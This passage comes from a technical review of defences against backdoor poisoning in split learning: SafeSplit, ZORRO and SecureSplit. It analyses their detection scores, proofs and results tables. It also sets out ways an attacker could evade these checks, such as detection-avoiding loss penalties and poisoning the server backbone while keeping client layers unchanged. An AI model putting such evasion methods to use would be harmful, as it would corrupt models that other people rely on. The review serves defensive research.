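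In the one test without an attacker, the model classified 66.6% of clean pictures correctly after 50 rounds with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it. The rejection rate can't be inferred from this small loss, because missing one client's turn late in training has little effect on a model's accuracy.

### Does the rotational distance ignore scale?

The second score is meant to capture the direction in which the weights move. Rieger and colleagues say it is robust to the scale of an update, which a client can change through its learning rate. If so, an attacker could not evade the test just by taking smaller steps. However, their published descriptions of the measure differ.

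The conference paper uses the angle between one backbone and the next. A corrected version says that this formula appeared by accident and replaces it with three steps:

- θ(t) = arctan(B_t)
- ω(t) = θ(t) − θ(t − 1)
- RD = ω(t)/2π

The server then adds up the absolute differences between one update's RD values and those of the other updates to get the score.

When x is small, its arctangent is almost equal to x, so these steps return roughly the size of the change. The table shows them applied to a single weight.

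| Weight before | Weight after | Plain change ÷ 2π | RD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.00318 | 0.00317 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.00637 | 0.00633 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.0318 | 0.0234 |

Doubling the change from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles the result. Dividing by 2π shrinks every value by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking. On this reading, the measure depends on scale, and for small weights the rotational score is close to an ordinary distance between two updates. The frequency score is also a distance between updates, so the two tests would be more alike than the labels "static" and "dynamic" suggest.

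An appendix to the corrected version gives a fuller construction, and Rieger and colleagues showed the same steps in their conference slides. The server arranges the weights as a matrix and computes the mean of each row and column. It multiplies each weight w by its row mean r and column mean c to get the point (wr, wc), then takes that point's angle from the horizontal axis. The angle is arctan(wc/wr) = arctan(c/r), so the weight's size cancels out. Only its sign can still matter, because a negative weight puts the point on the opposite side of the origin.

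Under this construction, moving a weight from 0.05 to 0.07 changes its angle only slightly, through the two means. The measure ignores the backbone's scale, since multiplying the whole matrix by three leaves every angle unchanged. However, a client controls the size of its update rather than the backbone's scale, and the angle still depends on the update's size. For example, if the row mean is 0.020 and an update raises the column mean from 0.010 to 0.012, the angle turns by 4.4 degrees, or 0.0122 of a full rotation. An update twice as large raises the column mean to 0.014 and turns the angle by 8.4 degrees, or 0.0234 of a rotation. The conference paper's formula has the same limitation, since a longer step in a given direction generally turns the backbone further.

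The appendix version also misses some changes to the weights. If two opposite corners of any rectangle in the matrix rise and the other two fall by the same amount, every row mean and column mean stays the same, so no angle changes unless a weight changes sign. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 weights but only 1,024 row and column means, so the score discards much of the information in an update. A client cannot easily exploit this, because it affects the backbone only through gradients.

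These problems weaken the paper's explanation of why the second test helps. Someone who rebuilt SafeSplit from the published descriptions could also end up with any of three different detectors. The problems don't invalidate the experiments, which measured whatever the code computed.

### The main results

In the default experiment, two of ten clients were malicious and poisoned 75% of their own data, which was about 15% of all the data. The IID rate was 0.8, except on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes), where Rieger and colleagues mixed the data fully.

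| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, undefended | With SafeSplit | Main accuracy, undefended | With SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, red rectangle | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| FMNIST, rectangle | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, rectangle | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
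| GTSRB, rectangle | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

On every dataset, SafeSplit reduced attack success to a level that a clean model could produce. For the red rectangle on CIFAR-10, attack success was lower than the 10.5% of the clean model described earlier, probably because that rate varies between training runs of a clean model.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because the undefended model was also under attack. On CIFAR-10 with the striped trigger, accuracy with SafeSplit was 3.9 points lower than the undefended model's, and 6.6 points lower than the 69.3% reached with no attacker and no defence. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because discarding the malicious clients' turns also discards any clean data they trained on.

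The next table shows results for the striped trigger on CIFAR-10, with one condition changed at a time. By default, the model was ResNet-18, 75% of each malicious client's data was poisoned, and the IID rate was 0.8.

| Changed condition | Attack success, undefended | With SafeSplit | Main accuracy, undefended | With SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID rate 0.6 | 44.7% | 0.0% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
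| IID rate 1.0 | 60.7% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 68.1% |
| 25% poisoned | 85.3% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 64.7% |
| 50% poisoned | 88.7% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| 100% poisoned | 24.0% | 0.0% | 51.0% | 64.5% |
| Simple convolutional network | 78.0% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 60.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 16.7% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| VGG11 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 43.0% |

Clean models also had an attack success of 0.0% on this trigger with all four networks, which makes the zeros less surprising. Even so, the backdoor left no measurable trace under any condition. SafeSplit also worked on VGG11, where the server could inspect only 69% of the model, but accuracy fell by 6.7 points, the largest loss in these tests.

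Accuracy differences of about two points in these results may be random variation. The VGG11 model scored 47.6% with no attack and 49.7% under attack, and poisoning is unlikely to have improved it. Rieger and colleagues report single figures without the spread between runs.

SafeSplit also kept attack success at 0% when the cuts in ResNet-18 were moved to leave two, three or four of its main blocks on the server. The result was the same with 5 to 20 clients, and with 10% to 40% of the clients malicious. The honest-majority assumption allows at most 40%.

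In these tests, malicious clients poisoned at least 25% of their data, or about 5% of all data. Attacks on vertical split learning have worked with only 1% of all data poisoned, and poisoning less data should change the backbone less. How well SafeSplit detects poisoning at that rate is unknown. Attack success and accuracy also don't measure how many poisoned checkpoints the server rejected. The server could accept a few weakly poisoned checkpoints and still end with 0% attack success if later honest training erased the backdoor.

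SafeSplit also helped against attacks that are not backdoors. It reduced the success rate of the label-swapping attack described earlier from 22.7% to 3.8%, compared with 3.4% for a clean model. Under an attack that maximised the loss, accuracy stayed at 64%.

Computing time grows linearly with the number of clients, because the server runs the slowest operation, the frequency transform, once for each stored model. The test code was plain Python with no parallel processing, so an operator could probably make it much faster.

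### Attackers who know the defence

Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who trained with a penalty for looking suspicious. The malicious client minimised

L = αL_class + (1 − α)L_ano,

where L_class rewards correct and backdoored predictions, and L_ano measures how far the poisoned model lies from a reference model. A smaller α puts more weight on avoiding detection. In some tests, the attacker knew the server's actual backbone, which a real client would not.

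| Weight on the classification loss (α) | Attack success, undefended | With SafeSplit | Main accuracy, undefended | With SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 63.5% |
| 0.50 | 60.0% | 0.0% | 66.4% | 64.1% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 0.0% | 65.9% | 63.9% |

In this table, L_ano is the rotational distance. SafeSplit reduced attack success to 0% for every α, which the paper attributes to the frequency test catching what the rotational test missed. A heavier penalty should make the backdoor harder to plant, but without a defense, success was highest, at 62.0%, when the penalty had the most weight. This was close to the 59.3% that the attacker achieved with no penalty. The penalty may have been too small to influence training, in which case the attacker was barely adapting.

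When the attacker penalised the frequency distance, the result depended on α. With α close to 1, it behaved like an ordinary attacker and the server detected it. With α close to 0, it failed to plant a backdoor. In between, the low-frequency constraint disrupted the model, and the server detected that too. Attack success was also 0% when the attacker penalised both measures together, or the plain distance between its weights and the reference model's. Rieger and colleagues suggest that the optimiser has to compromise between hiding and learning the backdoor, and that this compromise still leaves traces.

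These tests cover an attacker who hides within a single turn, but not one who adds a backdoor gradually over many rounds. The score gap between malicious and honest clients was widest while the model was learning and narrowed as accuracy levelled off, so Rieger and colleagues recommend stopping training once accuracy converges. An attacker who knows this could behave honestly until shortly before that point, but the paper reports no attack that starts late.

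## 2025: ZORRO makes clients prove that they inspected their own layers

SafeSplit's server checks only the backbone, because it never sees the heads and tails that clients pass to one another. ZORRO, which Sheybani and colleagues presented at the CCS security conference in October 2025, covers those two parts. Four of its seven authors had also worked on SafeSplit. Each client scores the changes that training made to its own head and tail, compares them with a few recent versions from other clients, and recommends the least suspicious version to the next client.

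A malicious client could give its own poisoned layers a good score. ZORRO therefore requires each client to prove that it applied the scoring rule correctly, and the proof keeps the layers secret. If a proof fails, the server can identify the client that produced it and exclude that client from training.

### Proving something without revealing it

ZORRO uses a zero-knowledge proof, in which one party (the prover) convinces another (the verifier) that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds two balls that look the same to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls differ in colour, she can answer correctly every time. If they are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times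 in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the man is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

In a zero-knowledge proof, an honest prover with a true statement passes (completeness), a prover with a false statement fails except with a tiny probability (soundness), and the verifier learns only that the statement is true (zero knowledge). In ZORRO, the prover is the client that has just trained, and its secret is the weights of the heads and tails. The client proves that it scored the heads and tails by the agreed rule, then removed and recommended the versions that the rule selected for each.

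The proof must also establish which weights the client scored, or a malicious client could score clean layers and pass on poisoned ones. Each client gives the server hashes of its new head and tail, 256-bit fingerprints that change if any weight changes. The proof covers only layers that match the hashes, and the next client checks the layers it receives against the same hashes. This closes the loophole that led Rieger and colleagues to inspect the backbone instead.

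In the example, a bystander would not be convinced, because the two friends could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. ZORRO's proofs likewise convince only a verifier who takes part and chooses the challenges. Each client therefore proves its statement to the server and the next client at the same time. If the next client is malicious and accepts a false proof or rejects a valid one, the server still has its own result.

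### One client's turn

The clients pass along a list of k checkpoints, with k = 3 by default. Each checkpoint consists of a head, a tail and the update that produced them, and the server keeps the matching backbones. A turn works as follows.

1. The client receives the three checkpoints and a pointer to the recommended one. It checks them against the server's hashes and verifies the previous client's proof.
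2. It tells the server which backbone belongs to the recommended checkpoint and trains from there.
3. It adds its own new model, which makes four. For each one, it arranges the update to the head and tail as a square matrix, applies the discrete cosine transform, keeps the low frequencies and adds up their absolute values. The sum is the model's poison score.
4. It divides the oldest model's score by β and multiplies the newest model's score by β. The default is β = 0.7.
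5. It removes the model with the highest adjusted score and recommends the one with the lowest.
6. It sends the server the hashes of its new model and update, proves that it followed the rule, and passes the list on.

For ResNet-18, the head and tail have 14,666 weights, which fit in a 122 × 122 matrix. The score adds up 1,891 of the frequency coefficients computed from this matrix. Like SafeSplit, ZORRO relies on the argument that a backdoor contradicts earlier training and so disturbs the low frequencies.

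The two adjustments keep training from stalling. If nobody is attacking, the client should remove the oldest model and continue from the newest. In an invented example, the three stored models score 10, 11 and 12, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Score | Adjusted score if the new model is honest | Adjusted score if the new model is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 10 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Second | 11 | 11 | 11 |
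| Third | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| New | 14 (honest) or 25 (poisoned) | 9.8 | 17.5 |
| **Removed** | | Oldest | New |
| **Next starting point** | | New | Second |

When the new model is poisoned, training resumes from the model scoring 11, not the more recent one scoring 12. ZORRO chooses the model with the lowest score, whereas SafeSplit returns to the newest checkpoint it accepts. In this case, ZORRO discards an honest client's work along with the poisoned model.

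The rule can also keep a new model with a fairly high score. In the example, the next client would start from any new model that scored below 15.7, and the rule would remove a new model only if it scored above 20.4. Suppose a poisoned model scores 18. Its adjusted score is 12.6, so the client removes the oldest model instead and training resumes from the model scoring 11. On the next turn, the poisoned model is no longer the newest and loses its discount. If the next model is honest and scores 14, the adjusted scores are 15.7, 12, 18 and 9.8, and the client removes the poisoned model one turn late, before any honest client has trained on it.

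A poisoned model that scores 15 would do more harm, because its adjusted score is 10.5 and the next client would start from that model. The next client's update could then look normal even though its model still contained the backdoor, since the score measures only what changed during one turn.

ZORRO's performance therefore depends heavily on β. On CIFAR-10, Sheybani and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 34.94% with β = 0.5, 3.16% with 0.7 and 0% with 1.0. With β = 1.0, however, the clients kept returning to old models, and main accuracy was only 23.58%. The paper reports only these three values, so it's unclear how far β can move from 0.7 before attacks succeed too often or main accuracy drops too low.

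The printed description of the proof differs from this rule by not dividing the oldest model's score by β when finding the lowest score. In the example with the poisoned model, it would select the model scoring 10, and a client that had correctly recommended the one scoring 11 would fail its proof. This is probably a mistake, because the printed version could also recommend a model that the client has just removed.

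### Why no honest majority is needed

SafeSplit scores an update by its distance to other clients' updates, so it needs most clients to be honest. ZORRO scores each update separately, so adding malicious clients does not change the scores of the honest ones. The list must still contain at least one clean model, or the model with the lowest score will be poisoned. Sheybani and colleagues argue that a list that starts with a clean model will always contain one, because each turn adds one model and removes one, and the rule removes the new model if it is poisoned. This argument assumes that detection works. In the example, three malicious clients in a row whose models each scored 15 would push out all three honest models.

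The score also grows with the size of an update, so doubling every change doubles the score. An experiment with other ways of scoring suggests that detection depends mostly on size. When Sheybani and colleagues used cosine distance, which measures direction and ignores size, attack success was 80.41%, the same as with no defence. Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, worked about as well as the sum of absolute values, with 2.65% attack success. The transform preserves the sum of squares, so the Euclidean length of all the coefficients would equal that of the untransformed update. It would therefore be useful to test how well ZORRO detects poison when it skips the transform and measures the whole update, but Sheybani and colleagues do not report such a test.

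ZORRO needs a clean model to start from, which can come from pretraining or a small clean dataset. Most of the experiments used a model that honest clients had trained for three rounds. For systems without a clean model, Sheybani and colleagues add a start-up phase. Every client trains for one round from the same random model, the list temporarily grows from k to N entries, and the last client applies the scoring rule to all of them. In tests with malicious clients at the front of the queue, this phase selected an honest client's model every time.

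### Checking the transform with random numbers

To prove a calculation, the client has to express it as a circuit, a long sequence of simple operations that the proof system can check. The discrete cosine transform would make this circuit very large. If M is the update arranged as an n × n matrix and C is a fixed matrix of cosines, the transform is

D = C M Cᵀ.

Computing it directly takes about 2n³ multiplications, or two billion for a client with a million parameters (n = 1,000).

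Instead, the client computes D outside the proof and then uses the proof to show that D is correct. ZORRO does this with Freivalds' algorithm, a 1970s method for checking a matrix product without repeating it. The verifier chooses a random vector r, and the circuit checks whether

D r = C (M (Cᵀ r)).

If the calculation starts from the right, each step multiplies a matrix by a vector, which takes only n² multiplications. The whole check takes about four million multiplications for the same client. Sheybani and colleagues found the check about 100 times faster than computing the transform inside the proof.

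For example, an update with only four weights, in rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), has a transform with rows (5, 0) and (−1, 2). Suppose a malicious client wants a lower score and claims that the 5 is a 2. The verifier picks one of the four vectors whose entries are 0 or 1.

| Random vector r | D r from the false transform | Correct result | Does the check catch the lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
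| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | No |
| (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (5, −1) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (5, 1) | Yes |

One check catches the lie half the time, and 20 independent checks miss it about once in a million. Drawing the random numbers from a larger set makes each check stronger. In *ZKSL*, Zheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a similar shortcut to verify table lookups. They prove that a false answer passes with probability at most 1/p if the verifier draws the entries of r from p possible values.

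The client must fix D before it learns r. Otherwise, it could build a false D that agrees with the correct one on that vector, such as the one in the table with r = (0, 1). The circuit therefore also checks D against a hash that the verifiers already have.

### The proof system and its cost

ZORRO's proofs follow the protocol for very large circuits in *Wolverine* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2020). The prover's running time grows in proportion to the circuit's size. With 5 threads, 400 MB of memory and a 200 Mbps network, the *Wolverine* implementation took 0.45 microseconds per logical operation and 1.6 microseconds per arithmetic operation. ZORRO needs both kinds because hashing a model requires operations on bits and scoring it requires operations on numbers.

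The software comes from the emp-zk library, which *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025) recommends for custom machine-learning applications that need to scale. The recommendation is not independent, because Sheybani and Koushanfar co-wrote both that survey and ZORRO. The main alternatives are non-interactive proofs, which anyone can verify later. ZORRO does not use them because they often need a trusted party to set them up and require much more computing power from the prover.

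The proof takes less than 10 seconds when the client's side has a million parameters. Traffic stays below 200 MB for up to ten million parameters. The next table shows ZORRO's peak memory use.

| Network and dataset | Client parameters | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 7,050 | 637 MB |
| WideResNet52, CIFAR-10 | 214,436 | 823 MB |
| WideResNet52, Tiny ImageNet | 419,336 | 943 MB |

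The number of parameters rises about 60-fold from the first row to the last, while the memory rises by less than half, so most of the memory use is fixed. Sheybani and colleagues compare these figures with ordinary split learning, which used 859.5 MB on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. Training finishes before the proof starts, so the same memory can serve both. But the team measured the proving time on a large server with up to 100 threads, and a phone or a Raspberry Pi would probably take much longer.

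### Results on six datasets

Besides attack success and main accuracy, Sheybani and colleagues report the poisoned removal rate and the better benign rate. If the list contains poison at 20 steps and the client removes a poisoned model at 17 of them, the poisoned removal rate is 85%. A high better benign rate means that the rule often passes over the newest honest model, which wastes honest work.

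In the default experiment, two of ten clients are malicious and poison 75% of their data, and the IID rate is 0.8. The experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet use 100 clients. On the forest data, the malicious clients poison 50% of their data. The results are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Attack success, undefended | With ZORRO | Main accuracy, undefended | With ZORRO | Poisoned removal rate | Better benign rate |
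|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.29% | 4.45% | 70.56% | 73.02% | 86.10% | 8.02% |
| MNIST | 100.00% | 36.99% | 67.72% | 99.25% | 100.00% | 3.79% |
| FMNIST | 100.00% | 1.38% | 84.67% | 86.22% | 58.81% | 6.57% |
| Forest Cover Type | 87.40% | 0.03% | 45.37% | 99.77% | 94.99% | 14.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.98% | 0.30% | 47.04% | 55.86% | 100.00% | 15.79% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.96% | 0.07% | 58.50% | 66.90% | 94.10% | 10.19% |

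With ZORRO, attack success falls to about the level of an unattacked model on every dataset except MNIST. Main accuracy is within two percentage points of a clean model's on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, it is 73.02%, compared with 74.63% without an attack and 73.40% for the hypothetical perfect defence.

The MNIST average is high because one run scored 100%, which Sheybani and colleagues attribute to a clean model's arbitrary response to the rectangle. The removal rate supports this explanation. If clients remove a poisoned model at every step where one is present, each poisoned model leaves the list on the turn it arrives, and no honest client trains on it. The other two runs must have averaged about 5.5%, which is still above the clean models' 0.23%, but the same effect could explain that too.

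### Low removal rates with little harm

The removal rate was only 58.81% on FMNIST and 55.48% on CIFAR-10 with two other networks, VGG11 and the much smaller MicronNet. But attack success stayed low in all three cases, at 1.38%, 4.82% and 5.64%. Sheybani and colleagues suggest that the remaining poisoned models were ineffective or that later training neutralised them. A simpler explanation is that the scoring rule can leave a poisoned model on the list without ever making it a starting point, as in the example with a score of 18.

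ZORRO's tests with attackers who poisoned 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their data support this explanation. The removal rate varied from 88.17% to 98.87%, but main accuracy, attack success and the better benign rate were the same to two decimals in all four tests. This would happen if the honest clients trained from the same honest models each time, whatever the attackers did.

A low removal rate can be harmful. With β = 0.5, the removal rate was 54.33%, almost the same as for VGG11, but attack success was 34.94%. It would be more useful to know how often the rule recommends a poisoned model, but none of the four published measures shows this directly.

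On CIFAR-10, ZORRO kept attack success between 2.78% and 4.61% for IID rates from 0.4 to 1.0, with main accuracy within half a point of the perfect defence. Attack success also stayed low as the share of malicious clients grew. It remained low with up to 1,000 clients, though main accuracy dropped slightly.

The results depended on k, the number of models in the list. With k = 1, attack success was 35.43%, because a new model replaces the stored one unless its score is more than about twice as high. With k = 2, attack success, main accuracy and the better benign rate matched those of the perfect defence, although the poisoned removal rate was only 91.91%. With k = 3, these three measures were slightly worse. Longer lists gave the rule more old models to return to, and at k = 40 main accuracy had fallen to 58.99%. A short list is also better for privacy, because fewer clients see each head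 and tail.

### Attackers who adapt

Sheybani and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to avoid a high score, all on CIFAR-10. One disguised its updates with noise, one trained with a penalty on unusual frequencies, and two changed their learning rates. The researchers also adapted two attacks from federated learning. The first, "A Little Is Enough", poisons only part of the attacker's data so that the updates stay inconspicuous. The second adds no trigger and teaches the model to mislabel a rare kind of picture that honest clients don't have, such as one airline's aeroplanes as trucks. Without a defence, the first attack succeeded on 78% or 81% of triggered pictures, depending on the share of poisoned data, and the second on 95% of the rare pictures.

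| Attack | Attack success with ZORRO | Poisoned removal rate | Better benign rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3.16% | 94.66% | 3.01% |
| Updates disguised with noise | 6.20% | 100.00% | 7.29% |
| Penalty on unusual frequencies | 3.16% | 94.66% | 3.01% |
| A Little Is Enough, 25% poisoned | 3.16% | 88.17% | 3.01% |
| A Little Is Enough, 50% poisoned | 3.16% | 94.17% | 3.01% |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 3.35% | 84.96% | 3.79% |
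| Learning rate 0.01 | 3.16% | 99.71% | 3.01% |
| Rare pictures | 1.27% | 90.55% | 4.80% |

Sheybani and colleagues write that attack success stayed below 4% throughout, but it reached 6.20% for the disguised updates. That figure isn't alarming, because the clients removed a poisoned model at every opportunity and clean CIFAR-10 models sometimes score as high. The frequency penalty is a weaker test than it appears. Its results match those of the default attack in every column, including the removal rate, so the penalty may have had no effect on the poisoned updates.

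Size mattered again when the attacker's learning rate varied. The poisoned removal rate was 99.71% at the higher learning rate and 84.96% at the lower one, but the attacker still didn't produce a working backdoor with the lower learning rate.

### What the proof does not cover

The proof shows that a client ran the check, but not that the check identifies poison. It also doesn't cover the earlier training. The next table lists what the proof exposes and what the score has to detect.

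| What a malicious client does | Does the proof expose it? | Could the score reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a false score | Yes | Not needed |
| Scores clean layers but passes on poisoned ones | Yes, through the hashes | Not needed |
| Keeps a model that the rule removes | Yes | Not needed |
| Trains on trucks labelled "bird" | No | Yes, if the head and tail change enough |
| Changes its loss function or learning rate | No | Yes, if the head and tail change enough |
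| Poisons the backbone and returns its own layers almost unchanged | No | No |

The last row describes an attack that Sheybani and colleagues do not report testing. A client could leave its own head and tail almost unchanged, but send gradients from mislabelled pictures to the server so that the backbone learns the backdoor. The backbone could probably learn it alone, because it has 99.9% of ResNet-18's weights. The client's score would then be close to zero, and the rule would recommend that client's model together with the poisoned backbone.

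The list would make this worse, because a model with a score near zero would never have the highest score, even after the division by β, so no client would remove it. It would also keep the lowest score, so each new client would have to start from it. If the low learning rate in the previous table applied only to the client's own layers, that test comes close to this attack, and the backdoor failed in it. A server-side check such as SafeSplit would examine the backbone. Sheybani and colleagues describe such checks as complementary and easy to add, but they report no results for a combination.

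Proofs can also cover the training itself. In ZKSL, a system for vertical split learning, Zheng and colleagues make each client prove that it computed its activations correctly and updated its weights according to the returned gradient. A similar proof for the U-shaped setting would prevent a client from leaving its layers unchanged, but it would take a lot of computation. With the VGG11 network, a ZKSL client needed about 64 seconds to prove one round of training on a 32-core processor and about 7 seconds on a machine with eight graphics cards. ZORRO needs only one proof for a client's whole turn, however many batches it contains.

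Even a proof of training would not stop an ordinary backdoor. Zheng and colleagues verify computations on the data each party has committed to, and assume someone else has checked that the data are authentic. A client that committed to triggered truck images labeled "bird" and trained on them as instructed would pass.

In *Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs*, Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues (2025) also attach proofs to what clients and servers exchange, and rely on trusted parties to generate and check them. Their proof covers the arithmetic of an update, showing that the new values equal the old ones plus the weighted change. To deal with poisoned data, they suggest giving honest participants a few validated samples that attackers don't know about. This separate safeguard would need trusted data, which a split-learning server usually lacks.

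## 2026: SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL filter activations sample by sample

A vertical split-learning server does not need ZORRO's proofs, because it receives every client's activations for each sample and can check them itself. VFLIP does this at prediction time and leaves the backdoor in the top model. SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL, both from 2026, check during training instead. In each round, the server examines a batch of samples, drops the suspicious ones and trains the top model on the rest. If the filter works, the top model never learns to respond to the trigger, and the server can classify new samples without a further check.

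Dou and colleagues published SecureSplit in January 2026, and ProtoGuard-SL followed in April. SecureSplit ignores labels and compares each sample with the whole batch, while ProtoGuard-SL compares each sample only with others of its own class.

### How SecureSplit decides which samples to drop

The server joins the clients' activations for sample k into one vector Eₖ. It then works through five steps for each batch.

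1. It compresses every vector to two numbers with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and draws a flat map on which neighbours stay close together.
2. It expands the two numbers into a vector as long as the original, using a polynomial kernel, which adds products and powers of its inputs. From a and b, for example, it can produce a², ab and b².
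3. It takes the median of the expanded vectors in each position. Together these medians form the centre, Λ.
4. It finds R, the smallest radius around Λ that holds at least half of the batch.
5. It keeps every sample whose distance from Λ is at most (1 + 1/(α + σ))R, where σ is the variance of the expanded vectors and α is a constant, 1.5 by default.

The fourth step assumes that most of the batch is honest. Dou and colleagues argue that an attacker who poisoned a majority would distort the model and reveal the attack. The fifth step keeps some of the honest samples that a radius of R would exclude. Poisoned samples tend to increase the spread, so the server enlarges the radius less when σ is large.

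| Variance σ | Factor with α = 1.5 | Radius if R = 2 | Honest samples outside the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.29 | 2.57 | 32% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 49% |

The last column is calculated, assuming that honest samples form one round, bell-shaped cloud on a two-dimensional map. In such a cloud, a share 2^(−f²) of the points lies farther out than f times the median distance. Real batches will differ, but the rule never drops more than half of a batch, and it will usually drop some honest samples even when nobody attacks. Dou and colleagues do not report how many.

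The variance σ depends on the scale of the vectors, but α does not. If every coordinate were ten times larger, σ would be a hundred times larger and the factor would fall towards 1, even though the samples' arrangement would be the same. The published algorithm has no step that fixes the scale, so anyone reimplementing SecureSplit would have to choose a scale.

A single ball is also a crude shape for data from ten classes. *Using UMAP for Clustering*, in the UMAP documentation, warns that the method does not fully preserve density and can split one cluster into several. The documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that UMAP clusters are not necessarily round. If the ten classes of CIFAR-10 formed a ring around the centre, they would all lie at about the same distance from it, and the enlarged radius would accept everything except poison well outside the ring. If nine classes were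 close together and the trucks were far away, the server would drop every truck. The accuracy that Dou and colleagues report rules out losses on that scale in their tests, but the algorithm does nothing to prevent them.

### The step that does most of the work

The expansion computes each vector from the two numbers left after compression, so it cannot restore the lost detail, although Dou and colleagues describe it as doing so. It can change which samples fall inside the ball. In this invented example, each sample has a single map coordinate, and the expansion adds its square. The centre is the honest sample at 2.

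| Sample | Map coordinate | Distance from centre | Distance after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Honest | 3 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Poisoned | 5 | 3 | 21.2 |
| Poisoned | −1 | 3 | 4.2 |

The expansion pushes the poisoned sample at 5 much farther out, but the poisoned sample at −1 ends up closer to the centre than the honest sample at 3. The outcome depends on where zero falls on the map, which is arbitrary in UMAP.

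Even so, most of the protection in the ablation tests on CIFAR-10 came from this step. Dou and colleagues ran the filter on the original, compressed and expanded activations. They also compared the enlarged radius with one that held half of the batch, and tried k-means clustering in place of the ball. Each range below covers five attacks.

| What the server filtered | Rule | Attack success | Main accuracy |
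|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | Half of the batch | 45–67% | 78–81% |
| Original activations | Enlarged radius | 57–70% | 78–83% |
| Compressed | Half of the batch | 42–51% | 76–80% |
| Compressed | Enlarged radius | 45–55% | 80–83% |
| Expanded | Half of the batch | 1–4% | 79–82% |
| Expanded | k-means | 17–22% | 82–85% |
| Expanded | Enlarged radius (SecureSplit) | 4–8% | 83–87% |

Compression alone reduced attack success only modestly, and the expansion then cut it about tenfold. The expansion is therefore an important step, but Dou and colleagues give neither the degree of the polynomial nor its constant. For this step they cite a physics review of the kernel polynomial method, a different technique that approximates the spectra of large matrices. The exact formula may matter less than it seems, since two other expansions also worked fairly well, with attack success of 4% to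 13% for one and 6% to 10% for the other.

The compression method mattered more. With principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, VILLAIN succeeded on 25% of triggered pictures, compared with 6% under UMAP. With t-SNE, another mapping method, the replacement-vector attack of He and colleagues succeeded on 27%, compared with 7% under UMAP. Keeping more than two dimensions also weakened SecureSplit against that attack.

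The enlarged radius improves accuracy but also raises attack success. Keeping only half of the batch gave the lowest attack success, but accuracy was three to six points lower than with the full method.

### Does the filter need a map at all?

The first two rows of the ablation suggest that poisoned samples are hard to see in the original activations, but Zhao and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their benchmark of vertical attacks. For each client, they scored a sample by how extreme its largest absolute activation value was among the training samples. They measured how well this score separated poisoned from clean samples using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 means guessing. The area was close to 1.0 when an attack worked and about 0.6 to 0.7 when it failed,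 with a success rate below 20%.

The check could work almost as well without labels. The areas measured with and without them had a correlation of up to 0.98.

The two findings probably differ because Zhao and colleagues looked at each client separately. SecureSplit measures the distance of the joined vector, in which three honest clients supply three quarters of the numbers and nearly all of the ordinary variation, so a trigger in the remaining quarter adds little to that distance. Looking at one client at a time removes this dilution and also points to the client responsible. A check on the largest value takes little compute and would be a natural baseline for both 2026 filters, but neither set of experiments includes it. The check would not be enough by itself, because an attacker who knew about it could keep the values small.

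### What SecureSplit achieved

In the default experiment, one client in four was malicious and poisoned 1% of all training activations. Besides using VILLAIN and the attacks of He and Naseri, Dou and colleagues built a backdoor from Fu and colleagues' label inference. The attacker infers which samples belong to the target class and replaces its activations for them with a fixed alternating pattern.

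| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, undefended | With SecureSplit | Main accuracy, undefended | With SecureSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 76% | 6% | 84% | 85% |
| Fu and colleagues, with a trigger | 72% | 5% | 82% | 85% |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 47% | 4% | 80% | 85% |
| He and colleagues | 72% | 7% | 83% | 83% |
| Adaptive | 79% | 8% | 83% | 87% |

SecureSplit kept attack success between 2% and 9% in all 20 combinations of attack and dataset, and beat VFLIP in every one. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed between 3% and 9% whether the server joined the clients' activations, averaged them, or took the maximum, minimum or median in each position. Starting the poisoning anywhere from round 20 to round 100 also had little effect.

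SecureSplit also worked with two clients, where VFLIP's voting rule, as published, cannot flag anyone. SecureSplit compares samples rather than clients, so it doesn't need several honest clients to outvote the attacker.

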